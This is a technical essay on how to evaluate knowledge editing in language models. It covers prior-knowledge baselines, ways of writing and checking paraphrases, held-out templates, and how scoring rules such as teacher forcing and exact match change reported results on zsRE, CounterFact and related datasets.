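The old model could already answer about 15,400 of the 60,000 target questions from zsRE and 2,900 of the 8,300 from SituatedQA. These scores would be close to zero if all of the target facts had been new to the model.

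Pretraining is one likely cause. The sentences behind the zsRE facts come from Wikipedia, and the versions of T5 that Lee and colleagues used had been further trained to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia text. The model can therefore have already learned a fact that is absent from $\mathcal{K}_s$.

Some answers are also easy to guess. A model trained on $\mathcal{K}_s$ learns which answers are common for each relation, and a person's name often suggests a likely country or language. De Cao and colleagues found that a smaller model, BART, answered 22.1% of held-out zsRE questions after training on others. This was higher than an earlier result on the original split, whose test relations don't occur in training, and they attribute the difference to their training and test questions sharing relations. CuQA's 25.7% is close to this figure, so it seems to be the ordinary accuracy of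 a model trained on other questions from the same set.

The 35.3% on SituatedQA is more surprising, because Google reports that the same model gets only 30.4% on the Natural Questions test set, and questions whose answers have changed should be harder than average for an old model. The model had probably trained on many of the target questions. SituatedQA keeps the original division into training, development and test questions, so its training questions come from the data on which Google trained the model. If the answer to one of these questions hadn't changed by 2021, the old model had already learned the "new" answer.

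A rough calculation shows that this could explain much of the score. In the comparison by Zhang and Choi, 56% of answers were the same in 2021 as in 2018. Only about 40% of their workers' answers matched the original Natural Questions answers exactly. The old model could reproduce about 97% of its source answers. Multiplying these gives

$$0.56 \times 0.40 \times 0.97 \approx 0.22,$$

or 22 of the 35.3 percentage points. But there is another possibility. If the 2,300 unexplained questions don't depend on time and the model had trained on them with the same answers, they alone would contribute about 27 points. The published figures are compatible with either explanation.

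### Subtracting and filtering

The simplest remedy is to report both the score before the update, $b$, and the score after it, $a$, and to count $a - b$ as the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on zsRE raised the score on $\mathcal{K}_t$ from 25.7% to 92.6%, a gain of 66.9 points. CuQA's F/U ratio, the number of source facts forgotten for each target fact newly answered correctly, appears to use this gain as its denominator. Fine-tuning lowered the score on $\mathcal{K}_s$ by 18.9 points, and $18.9/66.9$ is 0.283, close to the reported 0.284. Dividing by 92.6 instead would give 0.204 and make the method look less destructive.

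Facts that the model already knew also make a paraphrase test look better than it should. The fine-tuned model scored 85.9% on $\mathcal{P}_t$, only 6.7 points below its score on $\mathcal{K}_t$. But a model that knew a fact before the update can often answer either wording, whatever the update did. If every answer that was right before the update stayed right, the accuracy on the remaining questions is

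$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

This gives 90.0% for the training questions and 80.3% for the paraphrases. The gap is now 9.7 points, nearly half as large again.

This formula is valid only if the update leaves previously correct answers intact, and updates sometimes damage them. Researchers can instead filter the questions by asking all of them before the update and keeping only those that the model gets wrong. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) notes that existing editing datasets don't check whether the model's answer is wrong before the edit. It presents HalluEditBench, which is built by questioning each model about facts from Wikidata and keeping the verified errors. For example, a model may still name Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, and the edit changes the answer to Jakub Pachocki. Different models make different errors, so each needs its own set of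 questions, and scores for different models no longer come from the same test.

A careful filter would also test the model on the paraphrases, because an unedited model may fail one wording of a question and pass another. The filter only needs to check that the model lacks the new answer if the test is of addition or correction, but for a test of replacement it should check that the model gives the old answer before the update, since otherwise there is nothing to replace.

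Neither filtering nor subtracting accounts for correct answers in the wrong form. A model that replies "He studied in Zürich, at the university" fails an exact match with "University of Zürich". After the update it may pass only because it has learned to give short answers. A researcher can check for this by leaving some similar facts out of the update and testing the model on them before and after. If its accuracy on those facts rises too, part of its improvement on the target facts probably doesn't come from learning them.

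### Where the new answers come from

The source of the new answers largely determines the pre-update score. De Cao and colleagues took new answers from the model's own lower-ranked predictions. These are never the model's top prediction, so the pre-update score is zero. The edits are still easy, because the model already rated the new answers as likely. Lee and colleagues add that updates written by a language model give an unfair advantage to editing methods that rely on a language model.

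Meng and colleagues made the changes harder with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records whose false new objects initially score lower than the true ones. A model is unlikely to have learned these falsehoods in pretraining, so if it gives the new answer after an edit, that answer is easier to attribute to the edit.

Real changes are the most relevant to a developer, but they bring back the problem of prior knowledge. WikiBigEdit, by Thede and colleagues, compares pairs of Wikidata copies and separates the facts that changed from those that did not. This resembles CuQA's division, but edits to the database determine each fact's group. Each of the eight comparisons produced a batch of between 26,790 and 121,754 question-answer pairs.

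For each changed fact, Thede and colleagues also looked for a similar fact with a different object, to test whether the update disturbs the model's knowledge of it. They were able to combine about 3.9% of the changed facts into questions that need two steps. For instance, the podcast is named after the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so a model that has learned both facts should be able to name the company that makes the product podcasts are named after.

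| Source of the new answers | Example | Pre-update score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's lower-ranked guesses | The zsRE edits of De Cao and colleagues | 0% by construction | The model already rates the answers as likely |
| Invented falsehoods | CounterFact | Low by design | They conflict with other facts |
| Human annotation of changes | SituatedQA, in CuQA | 35.3% | Many answers may not have changed |
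| Differences between copies of Wikidata | WikiBigEdit | About 18% | Updated and newly added facts are mixed |

The WikiBigEdit figure is an average for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of questions they failed ranged only from 80% to 85% across batches. Among facts with known dates, the models were less accurate on those from 2023 and 2024 than on older ones, as expected, since their training data ended around then.

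Thede and colleagues applied updates to Llama-2-7b one after another. The model collapsed within a few hundred updates with ROME and MEMIT, two locate-then-edit methods. WISE, which keeps its edits in separate copies of some weights, avoided a collapse, but its accuracy fell to the pre-update level over the first 10,000 updates. Without the pre-update score, a developer could have mistaken the remaining correct answers for successful edits.

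Fine-tuning did better at this scale. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The model learned new facts well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but its performance then declined, eventually to the pre-update level or below. When they blended the newly trained matrices with the earlier ones after each batch, the model learned more slowly at first but outperformed the other methods after about 100,000 updates.

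Retrieving the stored question-answer pairs beat all of these, and at most doubled the answering time. On the trained questions, retrieval was nearly three times as accurate as the editing methods. It reached 78.6% on plain rewordings and 66.2% on rewordings in the voices of characters, though these are open-book scores. It helped little with two-step questions, where accuracy stayed near the pre-update level and the system found both necessary facts in only 10% of cases.

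### When a check for prior knowledge leaves almost nothing

Filtering can fail if the model and the dataset express answers differently. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, kept only the facts for which the unedited model produced the true answer, because they wanted to measure whether editing changes facts a model already knows rather than inserting facts it lacks. This worked on CounterFact. Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 all scored 0% on the new, false answers before editing, so any later success meant that the edit had replaced a known fact.

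On zsRE, Park and colleagues found that a stricter version of the same approach left only 144 of 19,086 items (0.75%) for Llama 3. The model also had to correctly answer the questions about other facts that test for side effects. They give no figure for filtering on the edited questions alone, which would have removed fewer items.

The main reason they give is the form of the answers. A CounterFact prompt is an unfinished statement, such as "Chrome was developed by", so the natural next word is part of the answer. zsRE prompts are questions, and Llama 3 often replies to them in whole sentences. Its replies began with "the" 4,902 times, "a" 445 times and "he" 388 times. A check that requires the reply to start with the reference answer rejects all of these, including any that go on to state the right fact.

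Form is probably only part of the explanation. One zsRE question asks which airport China United Airlines is part of, and the reference answer is Beijing Nanyuan Airport. As an example of how a model might reply, Park and colleagues give a full sentence naming Beijing Capital International Airport. That reply has the wrong form and also names a different airport. The filter can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows it but phrases it differently.

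Park and colleagues therefore used zsRE without the filter. Before any editing, Llama 3 scored 35.9% on the new answers, GPT-J 27.2% and Qwen2.5 34.4%. In this scoring, the model is given the correct earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing, and earns credit for each token it predicts correctly. If the answer is "University of Zürich", the model can earn credit for predicting "of" after "University" without knowing which university it was. So one check shows almost no usable prior knowledge in Llama 3 and the other gives it a score above one third, but neither is a good estimate of how many facts it knew.

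CuQA largely avoids this problem because it first trains the model to give short answers in the style of the dataset, so correct answers have the same form before and after the update. For a chat model, a developer could get a similar effect by asking for only the answer, with the same instruction before and after the update.

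## Writing the paraphrases and holding them out

After dividing the facts, a researcher needs another wording of the question for each fact in the test. The new wording has to ask for the same answer as the training question, yet differ enough that the model can't answer it just by recalling a memorised string. These requirements conflict because larger changes in wording are more likely to change the meaning.

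Researchers get paraphrases in four ways. People write templates that fit many facts, software translates each question into another language and back, a language model rewrites each question, or people write a new question for each fact.

### Templates written by people

Templates are cheap for human work. Those in zsRE cost Levy and colleagues about a dollar each, however many facts later fill them.

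The weakness of a template is that one wording has to suit every subject. *Forgetting before Learning* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the zsRE question "What city did Marl Young live when he died?" It lacks an "in", and if it came from a template, questions about women also say "he". Similarly, "What is x's job?" uses the wrong tense if x died in 1850.

If one of a relation's ten templates is wrong, about a tenth of that relation's paraphrases are wrong in the same way. But a reviewer can read all 1,192 of zsRE's templates in about a day, which nobody could do with tens of thousands of separately written questions.

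### Back-translation

De Cao and colleagues turned to back-translation because most of zsRE had no human paraphrases. Their other dataset, FEVER, a collection of claims that a model marks as true or false, had none at all. The procedure has three steps:

1. Two models from MarianNMT, an open-source translation system, translate the question from English into German and back into English.
2. Beam search, which keeps several probable translations instead of only the best one, produces 25 candidate paraphrases. The beam size is 5, so these are presumably five English versions of each of five German ones.
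3. The unedited model answers the original question and every candidate. Any candidate that gets a different answer from the original is removed.

In the notation of the four basic measures, a candidate $\hat{x}$ stays in the set only if

$$\hat{y}(\hat{x};\theta) = \hat{y}(x;\theta),$$

where $x$ is the original question and $\theta$ the parameters before the edit. The procedure needs no human labour, only 25 candidate translations and 26 model answers per question.

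The third step removes many bad translations, since a question that has lost its meaning will usually get a different answer. But because it compares answers rather than meanings, it keeps a bad translation if the unedited model happens to give the same answer. This is especially likely with FEVER, where there are only two possible answers. It also removes a good paraphrase if the unedited model answers it differently.

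The loss of good paraphrases biases the test. Only wordings that the model already treated as equivalent survive, and an edit is more likely to carry over to those. Suppose all 25 candidates for a question are good paraphrases, and the unedited model gives its original answer to 15 of them. After an edit, it gives the new answer to 90% of those 15 but to only 30% of the other 10. The score on all 25 would be

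$$\frac{0.9 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 10}{25} = 66\%,$$

but the filtered test reports 90%. These numbers are invented. De Cao and colleagues don't report how many candidates they removed, so the size of the bias in their own results is unknown.

The filter also gives each model a different test, as a filter for prior knowledge does. And it works poorly for newly added facts. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess differently for each wording, which makes the filter discard good paraphrases.

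Even with the filter, the generated paraphrases were harder than the human ones. De Cao and colleagues tested nine configurations on question answering, and all nine scored higher on human paraphrases, by 1.1 to 7.3 percentage points. KnowledgeEditor, for example, scored 92.1% on human paraphrases and 86.5% on generated ones. De Cao and colleagues suspected that some of the generated questions were not fluent or not equivalent to the originals.

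Lee and colleagues say they followed De Cao and colleagues in using back-translation for Natural Questions and SituatedQA, but they don't say whether they kept the filter. They seem to have removed some candidates, since back-translation alone could supply one for nearly every question. They have 32,000 paraphrases for 59,000 source questions (54%), but only 1,600 for 8,300 target questions (19%).

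A filter based on the old model's answers would produce this kind of imbalance, because the old model had memorised the source answers and would repeat them for most rewordings, but guessed at many of the target answers. Lee and colleagues may also have taken samples of different sizes, or dropped translations that came back unchanged.

After fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues' model had 92.9% accuracy on the SituatedQA paraphrases, only 2 points below its accuracy on the training questions. On zsRE, where the paraphrases came from human templates, the gap was 6.7 points. If they filtered the SituatedQA paraphrases, the gap there may be smaller only because the difficult rewordings were missing.

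Later editing studies often use a set of about 19,000 zsRE items, each with one back-translated question. Ni and colleagues print a full record from it:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question used for the edit | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? |
| Old answer | Trinity College |
| New answer | University of Michigan |
| Paraphrase | What university did Watts Humphrey take part in? |
| Question about another fact | who played desmond doss father in hacksaw ridge |

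The paraphrase wrongly uses "take part in" for attending a university. The error probably comes from German, which uses *besuchen* for attending a university and *teilnehmen* for attending a meeting, and *teilnehmen* can be translated back into English as "take part". Most readers and most models can still guess what the question means, so a correct answer is reasonable evidence that the model has learned the fact. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model may not have learned the fact or may have misunderstood the verb. The paraphrase is also a weak test because it changes only the last word of the original question.

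*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) still measures generalisation on zsRE with back-translated paraphrases and applies the test to models as recent as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can reword large numbers of questions and usually writes more fluently than a back-translation system. For WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each question with its answer and told it to reword the question so that "the given answer is still the only accurate answer". They included three examples, one of which rewords "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" as "By whom was the Mona Lisa painted?"

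All three examples keep the main words of the original, which probably leads the model to make small changes. One also changes the meaning slightly by turning "When was the Declaration of Independence signed?" into an "on what date" question. The answer "1776" is acceptable for the first question but incomplete for the second.

WikiBigEdit's rewordings in the voices of characters differ more from the original questions than its plain rewordings do, but they are harder even for models that haven't been updated. Before updating, the five models Thede and colleagues tested scored about 2 points lower on the plain rewordings than on the original questions, and about 7 to 9 points lower on the character versions. A 7-to-9-point gap on the character versions after an update is therefore not evidence that the model learned the new facts badly.

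The rewriting model can introduce new faults. It is given the answer, so it may include part of it in the question. Thede and colleagues used automatic filters to check that each question still contained the subject and the relation and did not give away the answer. It is harder to check that the answer is still the only correct one. That check is left to the rewriting model, often for facts that are too recent or too obscure for it to have learned.

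Rewordings written by a language model can be hard for an edited model. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) introduces FictBio, a set of 38 updates such as a new head of state or a new company headquarters. The people in it are invented, so no model can know them in advance. Gemini 3 wrote three rewordings of each direct question. After being edited with ROME, Qwen3-32B answered 90.3% of the original questions correctly but only 37.7% of the rewordings. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 96.5% and 63.2%. There are only 114 rewordings, however, so each one changes the score by almost a percentage point.

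### Writing a new question for each fact

A person who writes a question for a single fact can read about it first, choose the right tense and pronoun, and keep any date the answer depends on. This avoids most of the faults of templates and machine rewriting, but the cost grows with the number of facts. Levy and colleagues mention two earlier datasets made one fact at a time, with roughly 100,000 and 15,000 questions. At zsRE's price of about a dollar per accepted wording, writing one new question for each of CuQA's 60,000 target facts would cost around $60,000. The cost might be lower, since a question about one fact is easier to write than a template.

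Researchers therefore tend to save this method for small sets of difficult questions. Gao and colleagues wrote 32 questions by hand that each require several updated facts. One is who heads the local government of the city where the company that developed Android has its headquarters. The answer depends on two invented updates, that Google has moved to New York and that New York has a new mayor.

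A human writer who sees the training question is likely to stay close to it. Someone writing paraphrases for single facts can avoid this by working from the fact without seeing the training question, much as the zsRE workers wrote from example sentences.

### How much of the wording is new

Whether a test question is new depends on the training data as well as on the question. In the table below, the test question is always "Who runs X?" and the correct answer is Tomas Ruiz.

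| What is new | Training data |
|---|---|
| The pairing of fact and template | "Who is the chief executive of X?" and "Who runs Y?" |
| The template | "Who is the chief executive of X?" and "Who is the chief executive of Y?" |
| The format | A news item: "X has named Tomas Ruiz as its chief executive." |

If only the pairing is new, the model has already been trained to answer "Who runs …?" about other companies. It may even have seen both questions about Y, with the same answer, and learned that the two templates are interchangeable. If the template is new, the model has to rely on what it learned about the word "runs" before the update. If the format is new, the model has been trained on text that states the fact, but not on questions that have it as the answer.

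CuQA's zsRE test is of the easiest kind. Lee and colleagues held out one randomly chosen wording per fact but not its template, so the same template almost certainly occurs in training with other subjects. The largest version has 120,000 training questions in $\mathcal{K}_s$ and $\mathcal{K}_t$ together, so if it uses all 1,192 templates equally, each occurs about 100 times. The fine-tuned model's 85.9% on $\mathcal{P}_t$ is therefore its accuracy on familiar wordings in new combinations.

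This may also help explain why human paraphrases were easier than generated ones in De Cao and colleagues' experiments. They had trained their BART model on zsRE questions about other facts, which used many of the same human templates but had much less of the phrasing a German translation system produces.

Levy and colleagues tested programs on question templates that were not in the training data. They made ten versions of their data, and in each one they kept one template per relation for the test and another for development. For instance, a program might train on "What did x do for a living?" and get "What is x's job?" only in the test. They then copied each test set and, in the copy, replaced the new templates with ones from the training data. Both versions cover the same facts, so any difference in score comes from the wording.

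| Templates in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 86.73% | 86.54% | 86.63% |
| Not seen in training | 84.37% | 81.88% | 83.10% |

Precision is the share of the program's answers that were correct, recall is the share of answerable questions it answered correctly, and F1 combines the two. F1 was about 3.5 points lower on new templates. Recall fell more than precision, so the program also left slightly more questions unanswered.

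These figures don't predict the loss in a closed-book test, which could be larger or smaller. The program was given a sentence containing the answer, so it only had to understand the new question and find the answer in the text. A closed-book model also has to recall the fact. But the program was from 2017 and had learned much less about language in advance than a current model has, which would make new wordings harder for it.

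A closed-book version of the experiment would be easy to build from zsRE. For each relation, a researcher would choose one template, remove every question that uses it from both $\mathcal{K}_s$ and $\mathcal{K}_t$, and test only with that template. With ten templates per relation, this removes about a tenth of the training questions. Repeating the experiment with different templates, as Levy and colleagues did, keeps the result from depending on one odd wording.

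### From documents to questions

News usually comes as articles, and a developer may want to train on these directly instead of first turning each fact into a question. The test then has to measure whether the model can answer questions about facts it was trained on only in article form.

Allen-Zhu and Li studied this step in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), using controlled experiments in which they trained models on artificial biographies of 100,000 people. They distinguish fitting a text exactly from being able to extract the knowledge in it, because a model can do the first without the second.

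To test for extraction, they divided the people into two halves. They trained the model on everyone's biography but on questions about only one half, then tested it with the same kinds of question about the other half. The model had therefore seen the tested facts as statements but had never seen questions about these people.

Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) summarises the results:

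| Biographies in training | When the model trained on questions | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per person | After the biographies | 9.7% |
| Five wordings per person, with sentences in shuffled order | After the biographies | Over 96.6% |
| One wording per person | Together with the biographies | Over 85% |

With only one biography per person, the model could rarely answer questions about the biographies, even after training on questions about half of the people. Varying the text nearly solved the problem, as did mixing questions into the training from the start. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, mixing works because the model first learns the facts about one half from the questions and then connects them with the biographies, which helps it answer questions about the other half.

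These results come from 2023 models trained on artificial text, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a large current model. The design is still useful because it shows that a low score on questions can result from how the training text presented the facts. A developer who trains on a single press release and sees the model fail should try several versions of the text before concluding that the method can't store new facts.

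Gao and colleagues used more realistic updates, presenting each new fact in a short story written like a news report, such as a BBC article announcing an invented British prime minister. One copy of the model, given the story in its prompt, answered questions that depend on the new fact. They then trained a second copy to give the same answers, leaving the story out of its input about 90% of the time. Most of the questions did not ask for the fact directly. After an update about the head of McDonald's, for example, one asked for the slogan of the company the new chief executive leads.

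The trained model, again Qwen3-32B, answered 99.4% of FictBio's reworded direct questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. On 341 false facts from another set, MQuAKE-CF, it reached 96.6%. So a model can learn to state a fact from questions that need the fact only as an intermediate step. The model trained mainly on questions and saw the stories only occasionally, so this isn't a pure test of learning from documents.

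Gao and colleagues also changed the format of the test. They took questions that combine the new fact with older knowledge and turned each into a reworded question or instruction, a sentence with a blank, a true-or-false statement, or a multiple-choice question. A model fine-tuned on rewordings of the direct questions scored 86.5% on the original form and 80.2% on the new ones, while their own method scored 93.8% and 94.1%. The fine-tuned model had scored 100% on reworded direct questions, so an ordinary paraphrase test would not have revealed this weakness.

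### Checking the paraphrases

Each paraphrase should have the same single correct answer as the original question. "Who runs X?" is a fair paraphrase of "Who is the chief executive of X?" at most companies, but at a company with a powerful chair or owner it may have a different answer. One way to check is to give another model, or a person, a document that states the fact, ask both questions, and drop the paraphrase if the answers differ. Like De Cao and colleagues' filter, this removes paraphrases that change the answer, but it avoids that filter's bias because it doesn't depend on the tested model's existing answers.

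Dates and other qualifiers need a separate check. If a paraphrase drops the date from a question about who held an office "as of 2017", the correct answer may change. Dropping a word such as "first", "former" or "current" may also change it. A simple program can list the numbers, names and qualifiers in the original question and flag any paraphrase that lacks one of them.

No automatic check finds every fault, so someone should also read a sample of the paraphrases. Gao and colleagues read 200 generated questions from each of their three datasets and found faults in 11 to 20 of each 200. Most were needless repetition, but 4 to 8 questions in each sample were ambiguous, gave away the answer or did not require several steps. A few faults do little harm in training questions like these, but they matter more in a test. If 4% of the paraphrases are unanswerable, a model that has learned every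 fact will score about 96%, and a difference of a point or two between good methods means little. The sample should come from all of the paraphrases, because a reviewer who reads only the failures will remove faulty questions that models got wrong and keep faulty ones that models got right by luck.

The last check is how far each paraphrase is from the training data. A simple measure is the share of distinct words that two questions have in common:

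$$J(q, q') = \frac{|W_q \cap W_{q'}|}{|W_q \cup W_{q'}|},$$

where $W_q$ is the set of words in question $q$, without the subject's name. The value is 1 if the two questions use the same words and 0 if they share none. The Watts Humphrey questions share "what", "university" and "did" out of seven words, which gives 0.43. "Where did Albert Einstein graduate from?" and "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?" share no words apart from the name, so their value is 0.

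The comparison should cover every training question about the fact, not only the one the paraphrase came from. Gao and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their model on dozens of rewordings of each direct question in FictBio. With so many versions of a short question in training, a new rewording can easily match one of them, which may have contributed to the perfect score.

The drop in accuracy on paraphrases may also reflect how far their wording is from the original. When Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on new facts, accuracy on paraphrases was 6.4 points lower than on the training questions for zsRE and 21.9 points lower for CounterFact. This is weak evidence because the datasets also contain different facts, but it fits the impression that zsRE's back-translated questions stay close to the originals.

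A plain lookup's score on the test is a more informative measure. Lee and colleagues' switch compares each question with the stored training questions, and they tried returning the stored answer to the closest match instead of letting the model generate one. Of the 24,000 target paraphrases in the largest zsRE set, 96.4% had a match above the similarity threshold, and the stored answer was right for 97.4% of those. The lookup would get about 94% of the target paraphrases right, compared with 85.9% for the fine-tuned model and 89.4% for Lee and colleagues' own method with LoRA.

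The lookup also found a match for 18.6% of the paraphrases about source facts, and every answer it returned for those was wrong. But on the target paraphrases alone, the lookup beats models that are supposed to have learned the facts, even though it only matches questions to stored questions. A developer can run the same lookup on any set of paraphrases before using the set as a test. If the lookup scores as well as the updated model, the test needs new templates or a new format.

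## Scoring the answers

Editing studies mainly use four rules to decide whether an updated model has answered held-out paraphrases correctly: exact match, token match under teacher forcing, a comparison of two probabilities, and a judgement by another language model. These rules can give different results for the same model on the same question, and switching between them has lowered average scores by more than 50 percentage points.

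### One answer under four rules

In the earlier example of company X, Tomas Ruiz has replaced Anna Berg as chief executive. After the update, a developer asks "Who runs X?", and the model replies "The chief executive of X is Anna Berg." The model always outputs its most probable token. Each name is two tokens long. The probabilities for the first token of the reply were 50% for "The", 20% for "Tomas" and 10% for "Anna". The probability of "Ruiz" after "Tomas" would have been 90%, and that of "Berg" after "Anna" would have been 95%.

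Exact match compares the text of the reply with the reference answer after a light clean-up. For example, in *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) let the model write up to 32 tokens and cut the reply at the first full stop or line break. They then lowercase it and remove punctuation, articles and extra spaces. In an invented example, the cleaned reply is "chief executive of x is anna berg" and the reference answer is "tomas ruiz", so the model fails.

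Teacher forcing ignores the reply. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the test program joins the reference answer to the question and runs the model over both in a single pass. For a reference answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and a question $x$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}) = a_j\}.$$

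Teacher-forced token accuracy is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct earlier tokens. In the example, the correct answer is "Tomas Ruiz", but the model predicts "The" as the first token. The scoring program then supplies "Tomas", and the model correctly predicts "Ruiz". It scores 50%, although the reply it generated on its own named the wrong person.

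The probability comparison, which Meng and colleagues use for CounterFact, only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Here the model passes, because the new name has a probability of $0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.18$ and the old name $0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.095$.

A language-model judge takes the question, the reference answer and the reply as input, and labels the reply correct or incorrect. It would label the example reply, which names Anna Berg, incorrect.

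The table adds two more invented replies to the same question. It assumes that the judge reads the whole reply, and that the models that gave the added replies assign the new name a higher probability than the old one.

| Reply | Exact match | Teacher forcing | Probability comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The chief executive of X is Anna Berg." | Fail | 50% | Pass | Fail |
| "Tomas Ruiz has run X since March." | Fail | 100% | Pass | Pass |
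| "Tomas Ruiz. The chief executive of X is Anna Berg." | Pass | 100% | Pass | Fail |

Unlike the judge, exact match rejects a good answer if it is a full sentence, and accepts a self-contradicting one if the contradiction comes after the first full stop, because the clean-up removes everything after that point. Edited models do produce such contradictions. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example of a reply that starts from the edited fact, then retracts it and answers from the original knowledge.

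A teacher-forcing score of 100% means that a model that always picks its most probable token would begin its reply with the reference answer, though any text could follow. Scores below 100% are harder to interpret because the program replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that when a model writes freely, one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

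*CRANE* (2026) reports a case where teacher forcing and free writing gave different results, in a model that takes images and reasons in text before it answers. The edit was meant to make the model identify a picture of the UNAM Central Library as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit passed under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, its reasoning contradicted the edit.

### What models score without having learned anything

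The pre-update score also depends on the scoring rule. In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two recent open models before editing them. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 15.1% on CounterFact's paraphrases and 40.5% on zsRE's, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 14.7% and 32.1%.

The zsRE figures are probably high because the scoring gives credit for individual tokens. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* defines success on zsRE as the new answer being the model's top prediction, and reports 35.7% for an unedited Llama 3. That is close to the 35.9% that Park and colleagues measured for Llama 3 when they gave credit for each correct token under teacher forcing. The software behind both figures may well score each token separately.

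On CounterFact, a badly damaged model can score higher than an untouched one, because a model that produces noise will assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one about half the time. In *Spectral Characterization*, Llama 3 scored 9.4% on CounterFact's paraphrases before editing and 55.0% after 10,000 edits with MEMIT. The same number of MEMIT edits lowered its score on zsRE's paraphrases from 34.8% to 0.08%. The two sets contain different facts, but a method that works on half of one set is unlikely to fail on almost all of the other, so the 55.0% is more likely to reflect chance than learning.

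### How much the rules change the results

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues measured the effect of scoring. They tested six editing methods: MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and a form of fine-tuning called FT-M. They applied each method to Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, but skipped MEND on Llama-3-8b because the two don't work together. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so earlier edits could not interfere.

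The QAEdit study used 10,000 items each from zsRE and CounterFact, along with its own dataset, QAEdit, whose 19,249 questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, turning "To whom was Grete Stern married?" into "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", for example. From QAEdit, the study used only the questions that the model got wrong before editing, which numbered between 10,213 and 12,715 depending on the model.

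They then scored every edited model in two ways, which differ in four components:

| Component | Usual editing test | Question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question | The question after a short instruction to answer it |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own tokens |
| Truncation | At the length of the reference answer | At a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or line break |
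| Metric | Share of matching tokens | Verdict of a judge, GPT-4o-mini |

Averaged over all methods and models, the results were:

| | Edited wording, editing test | Edited wording, question-answering test | Paraphrases, editing test | Paraphrases, question-answering test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

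The new questions account for little of the drop, since scores also fell by more than half on zsRE, the set that earlier papers had used. Changing the test also changed the ranking of the methods. On zsRE's paraphrases with Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE fell from first in the editing test (97.3%) to second to last in the question-answering test (8.1%), while ROME rose from fifth (81.1%) to first (65.6%).

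The gap between edited wordings and paraphrases also shrank, from 16.4 points to 3.8 on zsRE. Many edits that passed only because of lenient scoring now failed on both wordings. Part of the gap that earlier studies attributed to poor generalisation may therefore depend on the scoring rule.

On CounterFact's paraphrases, 5 of the 17 combinations of method and model scored higher in the question-answering test than under teacher forcing. This may be because a free reply can reach the right answer after a few introductory words, whereas teacher forcing requires the answer from the first token.

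### Which component matters most

Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons to separate the four components, using Llama-3-8b, 3,000 QAEdit questions and every method except MEND. They tested only the wording used in the edit, so the effects on paraphrases may differ.

Adding the instruction to the editing test, with everything else unchanged, lowered the average from 97.1% to 80.5%. Most of the drop came from GRACE, which fell from 99.8% to 41.2%. The other four methods each lost between 5.5 and 7 points. GRACE looks up stored edits, and a few extra words in front of the question evidently made many lookups fail.

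The next table gives the averages over the five methods as the other components change one after another, with and without the instruction.

| Change | Bare question | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| From teacher forcing to the model's own tokens | 97.1% → 93.1% | 80.5% → 61.3% |
| From token match to judge | 93.1% → 90.6% | 61.3% → 54.5% |
| From truncation at the reference length to a natural stop | 90.6% → 29.8% | 54.5% → 34.4% |

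With the bare question, truncation accounts for about 61 of the 67 points lost. With the instruction, it accounts for about 20 points and teacher forcing for about 19, but GRACE distorts that comparison. Its score fell 38 points when teacher forcing ended, which left almost no points for the later changes to remove. For each of the other four methods, truncation accounted for a larger loss than teacher forcing. Truncation therefore mattered most in this experiment, and the choice between token match and a judge mattered least.

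Truncating a reply to the length of the reference answer can hide problems, because edited models often give the right answer and then keep writing. One model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the target answer "April 1st" but continued it as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Both replies count as correct after truncation.

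Whether such replies should fail depends on the purpose of the test. A user would find either one unsatisfactory. But the repeated name is good evidence that the model has learned the answer, and that reply failed only because the judge's instructions classed repeated answers as incorrect. The 29.8% therefore measures usable answers and probably underestimates how many facts the models had learned. To measure both, a developer can sort replies into correct, correct but followed by rambling, correct but later contradicted, and wrong. It would also help to check whether the unedited model rambles after answers it already knew.

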